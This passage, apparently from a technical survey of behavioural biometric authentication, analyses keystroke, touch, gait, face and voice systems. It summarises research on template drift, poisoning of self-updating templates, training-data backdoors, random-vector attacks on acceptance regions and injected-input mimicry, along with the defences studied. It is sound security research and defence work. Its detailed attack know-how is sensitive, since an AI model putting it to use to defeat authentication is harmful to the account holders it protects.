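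Parkinson and colleagues, who have the best measurements of slow drift, found that each week between enrolment and use added 1.7 percentage points to the chance of a wrong decision. They recalculated the threshold for every gap so a badly placed threshold would not add to the measured error. A real system that kept its original threshold would probably do worse, mainly by rejecting the genuine user more often. But the participants were still practising 40 assigned passwords, and a rhythm that someone has used for years may drift more slowly.

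*Active Authentication of Keyboard Users* (2018) found no drop in accuracy over gaps of one to seven days among 736 people. This is compatible with the password result, because the 2018 system used 550 keystrokes per decision, about 200 seconds of typing, whereas the passwords had 6 to 12 characters. The study also compared different groups of people at each gap, so a change of a point or two would be hard to see, and it had too little data to look beyond a week.

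### What tolerance costs

Suppose Anna's hold time for a key averages 100 milliseconds and the system accepts anything within two standard deviations of that. Other people average 130 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 30 milliseconds between them. All the timings follow bell curves.

If Anna types consistently, with a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds, the system accepts 80 to 120 milliseconds, a range that includes about 32% of other people. If her standard deviation is 25 milliseconds, the range is 50 to 150 milliseconds and includes about 74% of other people. The system accepts Anna about 95% of the time either way, so she would not notice the difference when logging in. Zhao and colleagues also measured how variance affects the size of the acceptance region in trained classifiers.

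No system would rely on one hold time, but each added feature is another chance to reject Anna. If she has a 95.4% chance of being in range on each of ten independent features, she passes all ten only 63% of the time. To accept her 95% of the time, the system must accept her on each feature with probability 0.95^(1/10), or 99.5%, which requires a range of about 2.8 standard deviations either side of her mean.

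More strangers fall within the wider range on each feature. The table assumes that all ten features have the same averages and spreads as the hold time above.

| Anna's standard deviation | Range on each feature | Others in range on one feature | Others in range on all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 72–128 ms | 45% | 0.03% |
| 25 ms | 30–170 ms | 91% | 38% |

Ten features therefore protect a consistent typist very well and an inconsistent one poorly. Real features are not independent, since a slow typist tends to be slow on every key. Anna would therefore pass all ten more often than calculated, and the system could use a somewhat narrower range. A stranger who is in range on one feature is also more likely to be in range on the others, so 0.03% is too low.

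### Whether noise hinders an imitator

Variation could also make Anna harder to copy. An imitator who watches her once sees one hold time, which may be far from her average. The imitator's own hold times also vary, so even that one is hard to reproduce.

But the imitator only needs a value the system accepts, not Anna's exact average or the value she would have produced today. Suppose the system accepts hold times within two standard deviations of her average. If the imitator copies one of her hold times exactly, it will be accepted about 95% of the time, whether her standard deviation is 10 milliseconds or 25. When her typing varies more, a single hold time tends to be further from her average, but the accepted range widens in the same proportion.

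The imitator's own unsteadiness is a more serious obstacle. Suppose they wrongly aim for 120 milliseconds instead of 100, with a standard deviation of 15. If Anna is consistent and the system accepts 72 to 128 milliseconds, they succeed on one feature about 70% of the time and on ten independent features about 3% of the time. If she is inconsistent and the system accepts 30 to 170 milliseconds, they succeed on all ten more than 99% of the time. The imitator's unsteadiness therefore protects consistent users but does little for inconsistent ones. A program that submits timings directly doesn't have this unsteadiness.

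Qin and colleagues tested a version of this with mouse movements. Their data came from 21 people who performed a fixed task of ten movements. They trained an authenticator for each of 18 people and treated the other three as attackers. A neural network generated a replacement for one of an attacker's ten movements, and the researchers added random error to imitate a person copying it by hand. They based the size of the error on an experiment in which people followed a moving target with a cursor.

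Despite the copying error, the authenticators caught only 4.8% of the attack samples on average, though their accuracy on ordinary samples was 91.3%. The attackers had full access to the authenticator when designing the movement, and nobody performed it. A person working from memory might copy it less accurately than someone following a visible target. Even so, the result is strong evidence that a little human imprecision isn't enough to defeat an attack.

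The researchers also trained a filter to keep only a few movements. It favoured those the user performed consistently, because wide variation leaves more room for an imitator's errors.

| Movements used | Accuracy on ordinary samples | Attacks caught | Attacks caught if the attacker also has the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 91.3% | 4.8% | n/a |
| Five | 85.1% | 46.3% | 28.4% |
| Two | 70.2% | 72.4% | 38.4% |

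Some of the improvement comes from ignoring the altered movement, so the filter works less well once the attacker knows what it selects. The rest supports the reasoning about tolerance, since attackers who had to copy a more consistent movement failed more often. But the variable movements also helped to identify users, so removing them made ordinary decisions less accurate.

### Allowing for context

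A system could tolerate unusual behaviour only when the circumstances explain it, instead of allowing the same variation all the time. The proposed system *LABBA* uses a language model to do this. It measures how the user blows at the phone, in a personal pattern that the microphone records for five seconds.

A neural network turns the sound into an embedding, which the system compares with the user's enrolled recordings. The system separately compares the number of blows, their lengths, loudness and shape, and the gaps between them. It puts the results into a short text prompt, either as labels from "very good" to "bad" or as scores out of 100 that allow for the user's normal variation. A small language model takes this prompt and returns a decision with a reason.

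The researchers recorded 50 people ten times each and compared the recordings in pairs.

| Method | FRR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity with a fixed threshold | 43.64% | 0.13% |
| Language model with labels | 18.27% | 0.21% |
| Language model with scores | 13.80% | 0.38% |

The drop in false rejects is large, but the language model's reasoning may not have caused it. The fixed-threshold system used only the embedding, while the language model also received the comparisons of blow timing and loudness. An ordinary classifier with the same information might have done as well, but the researchers did not test one. They also did not report how many genuine users the fixed-threshold system would have rejected if its threshold had been loosened to let in 0.38% of impostors.

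The 99.46% accuracy of the version with labels is also less impressive than it seems. The published rates are consistent with comparing all 500 recordings with one another, where 98.2% of pairs come from different people. A system that rejected every pair would therefore have been 98.2% accurate.

The tests provide even less evidence about context. The language model received only the comparisons between recordings, with no information about background noise or whether the user was standing. Participants recorded both sitting and standing, but each chose one environment for all their sessions, so the background may have helped to tell them apart. The researchers argue that the system would resist mimicry, replay and synthetic sound, but the only impostor samples they tested were other participants' ordinary recordings. A decision took 8 to 12 seconds on a laptop, which they accept is too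 slow for real use, and they have not yet checked whether the model gives the same answer each time.

### Updating the template

Drift needs a different remedy, because a tolerance wide enough for next year's typing would be far too wide today. Template updating changes the stored reference as the user's behavior changes. In the simplest version, called self-update, the system adds every sample it accepts to the template.

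Parkinson and colleagues describe several refinements from earlier research, including adapting the threshold along with the template and using impostors' samples as well as the user's. They recommend scheduled re-enrolment, in which the user supplies fresh samples. Dibya and colleagues instead send the user back to a login that checks both the password and its typing rhythm if behaviour drifts suspiciously during a session. That is safer than silently learning the new behaviour, but it could annoy users. When the session monitor accepted 5% of impostor samples, it accepted 83.5% of genuine ones, so it would wrongly challenge the real user at about one check in six.

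Self-update is risky because the system relies on its own earlier decisions. Suppose a template contains ten hold times that average 100 milliseconds, and the system accepts anything within 20 milliseconds of the average. A sample of 120 milliseconds is just acceptable, and adding it to the template raises the average to 101.8 and the upper limit to 121.8, so the next sample can be slightly longer. A user whose typing gradually slows produces this sequence naturally, but an attacker can poison the template by producing it on purpose until their own typing falls within the accepted range.

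Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic (2019), in *Biometric Backdoors*, measured how quickly this could work in face recognition. Their system started with ten photographs of each user and added every accepted photograph to the template. The simulated attacker knew the recognition network and had one other photograph of the victim. An algorithm designed coloured glasses that made the attacker's face a closer match to the victim's in the network, and adjusted the design as the template changed. The researchers drew the glasses onto photographs digitally.

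They tried this on 1,000 pairs of attackers and victims, with three recognition networks and three kinds of classifier. An attack succeeded if the system accepted more than half of the attacker's photographs without the glasses. The ranges in the table cover the three networks.

| What the classifier compares the new face with | Success after 1 poisoned update | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
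| The average of the stored faces | 1–4% | 9–20% | 77–97% |
| The nearest stored face | 38–61% | 93–98% | 95–100% |
| A boundary around the stored faces (a one-class SVM) | 6–9% | 35–54% | 81–94% |

The nearest-face method is especially weak because a single bad sample gives the attacker something to match, whereas an average dilutes it. Giving recent samples more weight, which helps a system keep up with drift, usually made poisoning faster. With the average-based classifier, this weighting raised the attack's success rate after three updates from 9–20% to 55–86%. The system still accepted victims almost as often as before, so they would have had little reason to complain.

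The attack was much less successful when the attacker designed the glasses on a different network from the one in use. Its success rate after ten updates then ranged from 5% to 30%.

Lovisotto and colleagues also proposed a defence that checks whether successive updates point in nearly the same direction, since poisoned updates all move the template towards the attacker's face. In their tests with the average-based classifier, this detected more than 99% of attacks at the second poisoned update. For a nearest-face classifier, detection at the second update may come too late, because the first update alone was often enough for the attack to succeed.

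The check also blocks some genuine updates. At the threshold where its two error rates were equal, it flagged 5% to 8% of them overall and 11% to 15% of those in which the user wore glasses. Typing could be harder to protect this way, because a person who is steadily getting faster also produces updates that point in one direction, and updating is meant to follow that change. The study shows that self-update can be dangerous, but it tested only faces, so it doesn't show how many updates an attack on typing or mouse movement would need.

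### Backdoors planted in training

An attacker who can alter the training data can plant a backdoor before the system is in use. This is a hidden weakness that makes the trained model respond in a chosen way to a particular pattern, called a trigger. In *Targeted Semi-White-Box Backdoor Attacks in Behavioural Biometric Authentication Systems*, Lahrech, Bennis and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in models for continuous authentication on phones.

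The touch and motion recordings came from 51 people who typed, read text, browsed a picture gallery and tapped the screen. The models learned embeddings from groups of three samples, and training pulled samples with the same label together. The simulated attacker copied some recordings of other people, added a fixed signal near the end of each and labelled them as the target user's. Training then pulled the signal towards the target's embeddings. The attacker knew the general type of model and how the system prepared its data, but could not see the model's internal values.

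In the table, the first figure in each pair is for a recurrent network and the second is for a convolutional network, which looks for short local patterns.

| Task | FPR, clean model | FPR, poisoned model | Samples with the trigger accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing | 16%, 18% | 24%, 27% | 29%, 35% |
| Reading | 18%, 20% | 23%, 26% | 31%, 36% |
| Gallery | 26%, 29% | 32%, 36% | 25%, 30% |
| Tapping | 33%, 33% | 40%, 40% | 41%, 48% |

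The poisoning made every model worse at rejecting ordinary impostors, who did not use the trigger. It also lowered the acceptance rate for genuine samples by 3 to 9 percentage points, a drop that an attentive operator might notice.

Lahrech and colleagues conclude that simple, repetitive behaviour is the most vulnerable, because attacks succeeded most often on tapping and least often on the more varied gallery task. But the clean models already accepted a third of impostors on tapping, so it is fairer to compare samples with and without the trigger on the same poisoned model. The trigger raised the acceptance rate by 5 to 10 percentage points for typing and reading, and by 1 to 8 points for tapping. On the gallery task, samples with the trigger were accepted less often than ordinary impostor samples, so the backdoor gave the attacker no advantage there.

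The high error rate for tapping also shows that low variation within one person is not enough to make behaviour secure, because each person taps repetitively but also much like other people. Whether a given tolerance is safe depends on how much one person's behaviour varies compared with how much it differs between people.

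## Acceptance region: how much of the feature space a model lets in

Some other people also type within the ranges that suited Anna. A program that submits numbers directly need not behave like a person, so its chance of passing depends on how much of the whole feature space the system accepts. Suppose it picks ten hold times at random between 0 and 500 milliseconds. The consistent typist's range of 72 to 128 milliseconds covers 11.2% of the possible values, so the chance that all ten fall within it is 0.112¹⁰, or about 3 in 10 billion. For the inconsistent typist's range of 30 to 170 milliseconds, the chance is about 3 in a million, although 38% of other people would pass.

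Most classifiers do not enclose the user's samples in a box like this, so random guessing can succeed against them. When Zhao and colleagues sent random vectors to trained models, the models often accepted them at a higher rate than they accepted other people's samples.

### Volume as the chance of a lucky guess

Zhao and colleagues scale each feature so that its smallest value in the data becomes 0 and its largest becomes 1. With *n* features, every possible vector is then a point in an *n*-dimensional cube with sides of length one. If *f*(*x*) = +1 means that the model *f* accepts the vector *x*, the acceptance region is

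*A* = { *x* in [0, 1]ⁿ : *f*(*x*) = +1 }

Consider an attacker who chooses each feature independently, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The chance of landing in any part of the cube equals that part's share of the total volume. Since the whole cube has a volume of 1,

Pr[ *f*(*x*) = +1 ] = volume of *A*

An attacker who submits random vectors to a model whose acceptance region has a volume of 0.1 needs ten attempts on average. The attempts are independent, so the chance of getting in within NIST's limit of five is 41%.

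The measured volume of the acceptance region depends on how the features are scaled. If one participant paused for ten seconds in the middle of a word, that pause becomes 1 and everyone's ordinary timings end up near 0. Most random vectors then contain unrealistically long pauses, so the volume mainly measures how the model classifies unrealistic input.

A system can have a large acceptance region without making any mistakes on real samples. In a simple example with one feature, all the user's samples lie below 0.5 and everyone else's lie above it. A classifier with its boundary at 0.5 has a false positive rate (FPR) and a false reject rate (FRR) of zero, yet it accepts half of all random inputs.

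Extra features do not necessarily shrink the acceptance region. Suppose there are 100 features, but the first still separates the user from everyone else. A classifier that relies on that feature alone makes no errors, yet it accepts exactly half of the 100-dimensional cube. Zhao and colleagues prove that training a perceptron, an early linear classifier, can produce this result.

### Why the region need not shrink with more features

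The user's own samples, by contrast, occupy less and less of the cube as features are added. To estimate how much, one can divide the range of each feature into *B* equal bins and count those that contain the user's samples, ignoring bins with only a few stray values. If the user fills *α*₁ bins on the first feature, *α*₂ on the second and so on, the samples fit in a region of volume

*R* = (*α*₁/*B*) × (*α*₂/*B*) × … × (*α*ₙ/*B*)

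If the user fills at most a fraction *c* of the bins on every feature, then *R* is at most *c*ⁿ. (The paper prints the exponent as −*n*, which would give a volume greater than 1, but its example for *c* = ½ has the right sign.) At *c* = ½, this bound is about a thousandth of the cube for ten features and less than one part in 100 million for 27.

For face models with 512 features, Zhao and colleagues found that each user's samples occupied, on average, about 6 × 10⁻⁹⁸ of the feature cube. This is a generous measure, since it includes everything between the user's lowest and highest values on each feature. Spanning roughly 65% of the range on every feature is enough to give a volume that small. Other people's samples occupied about 10⁻⁵⁵ of the cube, so nearly all of it was empty.

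Training doesn't push a classifier to reject this empty space. It minimises the total penalty for errors on the training samples, and a region with no samples adds nothing to that total, whether the model accepts or rejects it. The model's decision there depends on the general shape of its boundary, which is flat for a linear support vector machine (SVM).

The same problem arises whenever a classifier may receive inputs unlike its training data, and researchers call it open-space risk. *Open-Set Plankton Recognition* (2025) describes training that minimises this risk together with ordinary errors, with a setting that controls the balance between them.

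### Tests on touch, gait, faces and voices

Zhao and colleagues measured acceptance regions for swipes, gait (how a person walks, as recorded by a phone's motion sensors), faces and voices. The features for swipes and gait were quantities defined by people, such as speeds and distances. For faces and voices, the features were embeddings from existing neural networks.

On each dataset, the researchers trained four kinds of classifier, with each person in turn as the target user. They used 70% of the data for training and the rest for testing, with equal numbers of samples from the target and from everyone else. They then gave every model one million random vectors and averaged the results over 50 repetitions.

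In each pair below, the first figure is the share of random vectors the model accepted, which estimates the volume of its acceptance region. The second is the FPR at the threshold where the FPR and FRR were about equal.

| Data | People | Features | Linear SVM | SVM with Gaussian kernel | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touch | 35 | 27 | 49%, 32.5% | 41%, 26.5% | 23%, 21% | 30%, 32.5% |
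| Gait | 30 | 562 | 24%, 16% | 18%, 14% | 3%, 9% | 20%, 21.5% |
| Face | 100 | 512 | 15%, 5% | 1%, 4% | 78%, 3% | 10%, 9.5% |
| Voice | 118 | 1,024 | 8%, 3% | 0%, 2% | 1%, 4% | 8%, 11.5% |

The volume of the acceptance region exceeded the FPR in nine of the 16 combinations. For touch, the linear SVM had a volume of 0.49 and an FPR of 0.325, and the random forest had a volume of 0.23 and an FPR of 0.21. The touch users' own samples occupied less than 0.00013 of the cube on average, so even the random forest accepted a region over a thousand times larger than the one those samples occupied.

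These touch models were already poor. They classified one swipe at a time, and the swipes came from everyday use of borrowed phones over a long period. An attacker could have got in nearly as often with somebody else's swipes as with random numbers. The random forest for faces is more worrying because it accepted 78% of random vectors despite an equal error rate (EER) of only 3%. Anyone choosing a face model by EER would have preferred it to the SVM with a Gaussian kernel, which had an EER of 4% but accepted only 1% of random vectors.

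That result is also a reason not to simply rank behavioural biometrics below faces. Averaged over the four classifiers, the models accepted 36% of random vectors for touch, 26% for faces, 16% for gait and 4% for voices. Gait, which is also behavioural, did better than faces, but only because the random forest raised the average for faces. The choice of classifier mattered at least as much as the choice of biometric.

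In some of the nine cases, the FPR is close to the volume. The people who served as impostors had also supplied training samples, which Georgiev and colleagues found lowers error rates. Zhao and colleagues argue that this probably lowers the volume too, and so does not exaggerate their results. But it also makes the FPR lower than it would be against people the model had not been trained on. Against such people, the FPR might have exceeded the volume for the touch forest and for the neural network on faces, though this is very unlikely for the face forest.

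The averages hide large differences between users. With the random forest for voices, the average volume was 0.01, but one user had a volume close to 1 and two others had about 0.5 and 0.3. Those three could account for the entire average. Some gait users had volumes close to 1 when their FPR was about 20%. An attacker who doesn't care which account they enter would look for such users.

Zhao and colleagues point out that with a volume of 0.78, an attacker gets in within two attempts on average. This holds for a single user whose model has that volume. If the figure instead means that 78% of users have a volume near 1 and the others near 0, the attacker gets into most accounts on the first attempt and almost never gets into the rest.

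Raising the threshold to reduce false acceptances often did little to shrink the acceptance region. For the SVMs and some of the neural networks, its volume stayed nearly the same over a wide range of thresholds. On gait data, every classifier except the forest still accepted a substantial share of random vectors at thresholds that rejected almost all genuine samples, so raising the threshold would lock out the real user before the attacker. A linear SVM can easily behave this way, because a random vector may score higher than any genuine sample.

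Only the random forests became much safer at stricter thresholds. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because each tree trains on a different selection of the data. The trees therefore classify vectors in empty space differently, and few of those vectors are accepted by nearly all the trees.

### How one person's variation enlarges the region

To find out why some users had such large regions, Zhao and colleagues created artificial data for 50 users with 50 features, each following a bell curve. They set the standard deviation of every feature to 0.2 for 49 users and varied it from 0.05 to 0.35 for the remaining user.

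As it rose, the volume of that user's acceptance region climbed towards 1 with all four classifiers, while the user's FPR and FRR increased only slightly. The average error rates for the whole system hardly changed, so a company that tested only those would not notice that one customer's account accepted almost any input.

Part of the explanation may be that random vectors are widely scattered. Values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of about 0.29, which is closer to a very inconsistent user's than to everyone else's 0.2. A classifier that has learned to associate scattered values with one user will tend to assign random vectors to that user.

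Variation among other people has the opposite effect. In a second experiment, the researchers held one user's standard deviation at 0.2 and changed everyone else's. When the others varied less than this user, the user's acceptance region was large, even though the model made very few errors on real samples. The region shrank as the others varied more, because their samples spread into more of the space around the user's and the classifier had to draw its boundary closer.

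Increasing the number of artificial users from 25 to 150 slightly lowered the volume of the acceptance region and slightly raised the FPR. Each training set still had as many samples from other people as from the user, so this experiment shows the effect of a greater variety of people but not of more data. Even so, it suggests that a service cannot rely on a growing customer base to fill the empty space.

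### Random vectors and random recordings

Many systems accept only raw recordings, such as lists of touch points or photographs, and compute the feature vectors themselves. Zhao and colleagues therefore also generated 100,000 random touch traces, in which each point depended on earlier ones, and 100,000 pictures of randomly coloured pixels.

| Classifier | Touch: random vectors accepted | Touch: random recordings accepted | Face: random vectors accepted | Face: random recordings accepted |
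|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 49% | 45% | 15% | 12% |
| SVM with Gaussian kernel | 41% | 40% | 1% | 9% |
| Random forest | 23% | 18% | 78% | 2% |
| Neural network | 30% | 32% | 10% | 10% |

For touch, the two attacks worked about equally well, but for faces either one could work much better than the other, depending on the model. The random forest for faces that accepted 78% of random vectors accepted only 2% of random pictures. The SVM with a Gaussian kernel accepted a much larger share of random pictures than of random vectors.

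These differences arise because random recordings do not produce random features. All the touch traces together covered less than three millionths of the cube, and the pictures covered about 10⁻³⁹⁰ of it. If such a cluster lies on the user's side of the boundary, the model accepts most of it, however small the rest of the acceptance region is. The cluster lay away from the target users' own samples, and the region for the pictures overlapped with that of only one person in the dataset, so the classifiers had learned nothing about that part of the feature space.

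The distinction between random vectors and random recordings matters when a system checks its input for consistency. A typing system could reject most random vectors by checking that the intervals add up, but that check would not stop a random recording, because the system computes all the intervals from the same key events and they always agree.

### Adding noise to the training data

One possible remedy is to add training examples in the empty parts of the feature space, so that the model learns to reject those regions. Zhao and colleagues generated artificial vectors for each user and labelled them as impostors during training. A third of the training samples then came from the user, a third came from other people and a third were artificial.

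They drew the noise from a beta distribution, a family of curves for values between 0 and 1. The formula puts most values near the two ends of the range, although they describe it as noise around the user's vectors. For each feature, more of the noise falls near the end farther from the user's average. The noise therefore represents values unlike the user's and covers little of the range where genuine samples lie.

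The next table shows the results after training with noise. Like the first table, it lists the share of random vectors accepted, followed by the FPR.

| Data | Linear SVM | SVM with Gaussian kernel | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touch | 1%, 34% | 3%, 26.5% | 0%, 21% | 0%, 37.5% |
| Gait | 4%, 16% | 4%, 14% | 0%, 9% | 0%, 17% |
| Face | 11%, 6.5% | 1%, 4% | 0%, 3% | 4%, 6.5% |
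| Voice | 6%, 3% | 0%, 2% | 0%, 4% | 2%, 9% |

After the change, the share of random vectors accepted by the random forest for faces fell from 78% to almost none, while its FPR stayed the same. The FPR stayed the same or improved in 13 of the 16 combinations. In the other three, it rose by 1.5 percentage points for the linear SVM on both touch and faces, and by 5 points for the neural network on touch.

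The volume stayed above the FPR in two cases in Zhao and colleagues' figures, although they write that it fell below the FPR in every case. The linear SVM still accepted 11% of random vectors for faces, where its FPR was 6.5%, and 6% for voices, where its FPR was 3%. This is not surprising, because a flat boundary cannot enclose a user's genuine samples, however much noise surrounds them.

The zeros are rounded averages, so a volume reported as 0% could be nearly 0.5%, which is 50 times the false match rate that NIST permits. Adding noise also failed to protect two of the vulnerable users of the voice forest. It doubled the number of impostor examples in training, which might by itself have made the classifiers more likely to reject. The experiment did not separate that effect from the effect of the noise's position in the feature space.

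Against random recordings, noise alone achieved little, as the middle column of figures shows.

| Random recordings accepted | No defence | Noise in training | Noise and random recordings in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touch, linear SVM | 45% | 44% | 0% |
| Touch, SVM with Gaussian kernel | 40% | 36% | 1% |
| Touch, random forest | 18% | 5% | 0% |
| Touch, neural network | 32% | 26% | 0% |
| Face, linear SVM | 12% | 14% | 0% |
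| Face, SVM with Gaussian kernel | 9% | 9% | 0% |
| Face, random forest | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| Face, neural network | 10% | 6% | 3% |

Noise scattered across a 512-dimensional cube has no realistic chance of landing in a region that occupies 10⁻³⁹⁰ of its volume. The researchers therefore also computed feature vectors from random recordings and added them to the training data, labelled as impostors. The false positive rate rose most for the neural network on touch, from 32.5% without any defence to 38%. It rose from 5% to 7.5% for the linear SVM on faces and barely changed for most of the other models.

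This second step worked well against the kind of recording the model had trained on. Touch traces generated by a different random process might cluster elsewhere in the cube, where the model would have no examples.

### Later tests and defences

The models in these experiments date from 2020, but later studies found the same weakness in other data. In *iCTGAN*, Mo and Kumar (2022) repeated the gait experiment on the original dataset and two new ones, with the same four kinds of classifier. They also created artificial impostors with a pair of neural networks instead of scattered noise. They trained the pair on real impostor samples, one network to generate imitations and the other to score how realistic they were. The table gives the average share of random vectors accepted.

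| Gait dataset | People | No defence | Noise in training | Generated impostors in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone at the waist (original data) | 30 | 12% | 1% | 0.75% |
| Phone in a trouser pocket | 55 | 4.75% | 0.25% | 0% |
| Smartwatch | 40 | 7.75% | 3.75% | 2.5% |

The 2020 models accepted 16% of the feature space on the original dataset, so the replication found a somewhat smaller acceptance region. Both defences reduced it in all three datasets. The generated impostors did slightly better, which is a little odd, because samples that resemble real impostors should leave most of the empty space untouched. Mo and Kumar credit the greater variety that these samples add to the impostor class. Error rates on ordinary samples stayed about the same, except for the neural network on smartwatch data. With generated impostors, the average of its FPR and FRR reached 13.7%, well above the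 other classifiers, and the researchers did not know why.

For touch, *GANTouch* reports a similar test on 117 people. Its models judged five consecutive swipes at a time and were much more accurate than the touch models of 2020, wrongly rejecting only 3% to 4.5% of genuine attempts. Without a defence, they still accepted 7% to 12% of ordinary impostors and 9% to 27% of random vectors, depending on the classifier.

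The defence in that study used artificial samples of both the user and the impostors. It reduced the acceptance of random vectors to between 4% and 23%, so some classifiers were still easy to fool. Gradient-boosted trees were among the best at rejecting ordinary impostors but did badly against random vectors, another case where relying on the usual test would have meant choosing the wrong model.

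Machine-learning classifiers can be very confident about input unlike anything in their training data, and random vectors are one example of such input. A common remedy is to add noise, corrupted samples or unrelated data to the training set. *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) argues that these additions follow rules of thumb and do not target the regions where overconfident mistakes are most likely. For example, beta noise failed against random recordings because the recordings fell in a region the noise would never have reached.

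### Matching by distance

A system can also avoid much of the problem by measuring how far a vector lies from the user's template. Zhao and colleagues tested one such method on artificial data. It averaged the user's training vectors and accepted a new vector if its angle to that average was small enough. The acceptance region's volume was close to zero without any added noise, but the EER was higher than for the SVMs and the random forest tested on the same data.

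None of these experiments included typing or mouse movement, but for typing one can calculate the volume for the scaled Manhattan distance. With *n* features, a threshold *T* and usual variations *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, the accepted region has a volume of

(2*T*)ⁿ × *s*₁ × *s*₂ × … × *s*ₙ / *n*!

The earlier example, "cat", had five features, a threshold of 5, and variations of 10 milliseconds for each of the three hold times and 20 for each of the two flight times. The formula gives an acceptance region with a volume of about 333 million. If each feature can take values across a span of 500 milliseconds, the whole space has a volume of 500⁵, and the system accepts about one random vector in 94,000. The chance will usually be far smaller for longer passwords, although the exact figure depends on the threshold and on how much the user's typing varies.

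The embedding systems that now lead in typing take raw key timings as input, and the network may map every random series of timings to the same small area. The results for random pictures are therefore a better guide to these systems than the near-zero acceptance volume of a simple distance measure. How these systems would respond to random timings is an open question.

A recent experiment shows that comparing a vector with the user's own samples does not guarantee a small region. In *Evaluating a Bimodal User Verification Robustness Against Synthetic Data Attacks*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2025) built models for 86 users, training each only on the genuine user's samples. Each model compared how isolated a new vector was with how tightly packed its nearest neighbours were. Zhao and colleagues had expected one-class models like these to have small regions if they worked like distance measures.

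The prediction held for the gesture of picking up a phone. The models accepted 89.1% of genuine samples, 4.73% of other people's and no random vectors. For faces, they accepted 98.23% of genuine samples and only 0.44% of other people's, but 20.93% of random vectors. Creating these vectors took slightly more information than creating those of 2020, because the researchers picked the numbers from the range of values in the user's own training data.

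20.93% is 18 out of 86, which suggests that 18 face models accepted nearly every random vector and the other 68 accepted almost none. Geometry would explain this split. In a space with 512 dimensions, random vectors all lie at almost the same distance from any given point, so a rule based on distance tends to accept or reject nearly all of them. If so, a user with one of the 18 weak models would have had almost no protection against random vectors, even though the impostor acceptance rate across the system was less than half a percent.

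When the acceptance region is small, blind guessing fails, but an attacker who learns from the system's response to each attempt can still succeed. Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman (2026) showed this for face matching in *How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?*

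## Mutable features: what an attacker can change

An attacker who knows of a feature vector that the system accepts can supply it only if the features are mutable. Garcia and colleagues combine mutability with fuzziness, but the table lists them separately.

| | Easy to change | Hard to change |
|---|---|---|
| **Varies between readings** | Typing rhythm | The shape of a face |
| **Stays exactly the same** | The browser version that a computer reports | A secret key held in secure hardware |

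Camera images of the same face vary with light and angle, but nobody can reshape their skull to match someone else's. A browser version is an exact piece of text, yet a program contacting a website can report any version. A key in secure hardware is both exact and well protected, because the chip uses it to answer requests without revealing it.

Fuzziness affects how many values a system accepts, and an attacker's ability to supply one of them depends on the feature's mutability. Mutability depends partly on how the input reaches the system. People can't change their faces at will, but anyone can edit a picture of a face, so the face is a mutable feature in a system that accepts uploaded pictures.

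### Routes into the system

A person at the device has to perform the behaviour by hand, so their skill, memory and unsteadiness limit what they can do. A robot can repeat a stored movement with less variation, but the touchscreen still has to register its finger as it would a person's. Software that can send key presses or touches to the operating system can give them any times and positions. If the authentication system accepts finished feature vectors, the software can set every value directly.

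Tey, Gupta and Gao (2013), in *I can be You*, note that a program can deliver any typing rhythm unless the system verifies that the data came directly from the owner. *Evaluation Scheme to Analyze Keystroke Dynamics Methods* (2024) concludes that typing is hard to imitate by watching someone type, but easy to copy with software that records keystrokes if the system checks only rhythm.

Even injected timings may look wrong. Some of the computers that Tey and colleagues used updated their clocks only about every 16 milliseconds, so their timings were all roughly multiples of 16. A keyboard on such a computer could not have produced a hold time of 103 milliseconds, though an attacker who knew this could round the value.

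Attackers must also know what behaviour to supply, and that behaviour is not secret. Khan, Hengartner and Vogel (2020) point out in *Mimicry Attacks on Smartphone Keystroke Authentication* that a phone app can record its users' touches within the app without special permission, and that a friend or colleague can ask the victim to type something on another phone.

However, a recording from another phone is not always a good guide. Khan and colleagues had 15 people type on three phone models. Timings and touch positions carried over fairly well between phones, but pressure and contact area did not. One model reported the same pressure for every touch, and another reported the same contact area every time. An attacker typing on such a phone does not need to imitate that feature.

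### Why some accepted vectors are out of reach

An attacker who can't submit vectors directly can use an accepted vector only if some real input produces it. Most combinations of feature values are impossible because the features depend on one another. Some of these relationships are arithmetic, as with the 12 numbers for "cat" that depend on five intervals. Others are physical, such as touch pressure and contact area, which tend to rise together because pressing harder flattens the fingertip. A system can check the arithmetic relationships exactly but the physical ones only approximately.

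This obstacle does not always offer much protection. In the 2020 tests by Zhao and colleagues, random touch recordings fooled the touch models about as often as random vectors did.

An imitator also has less to learn when features depend on one another. Khan and colleagues studied a phone system that computes 24 features for each pair of letters. Fourteen describe position, and all of them follow from where the finger lands and lifts on the two keys. Four describe timing, and two of these, the hold time and the gap between keys, determine the other two. The remaining six describe contact with the screen and mostly rise and fall together.

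In data from 28 people, the researchers found that an attacker could focus on six features: hold time, the gap between keys, pressure, contact area and the two coordinates of the touch. Hold time, pressure and contact area hardly varied from key to key, so an attacker could learn them once for each victim.

Keystrokes and swipes differ in how many measurements a single change affects. If someone typing "cat" presses "a" 20 milliseconds later but releases it at the same moment, the flight time from "c" rises from 45 to 65 milliseconds and the hold time of "a" falls from 110 to 90. The other three intervals stay the same. Someone learning a short password can therefore correct one key at a time, because each correction affects only that key's hold time and the flight times on either side of it.

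Moving one point in a path changes much more. The three-point mouse movement used earlier ran from (100, 100) through (130, 140) to (190, 140). Moving its middle point to (145, 120) has the following results.

| Feature | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the first step | 1,000 pixels a second | 985 pixels a second |
| Speed of the second step | 2,000 pixels a second | 1,641 pixels a second |
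| Turn at the middle point | 53 degrees | 0 degrees |
| Length of the path | 110 pixels | 98 pixels |
| Straightness | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The same arithmetic applies to swipes. In *Forgery-Resistant Touch-based Authentication on Mobile Devices*, Gong, Moazzezi and colleagues (2016) counted about 30 features per swipe, several of which change whenever one touch point does. They therefore expected that people would find swipes much harder to imitate than typing.

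Gong and colleagues also proposed that a phone send the server only features, not the raw swipes. Someone who stole the features would then have to work out a finger movement that produces them. That would make the theft less useful, but many slightly different movements can produce similar features, and the attacker needs only one that the system accepts.

### Learning someone else's typing

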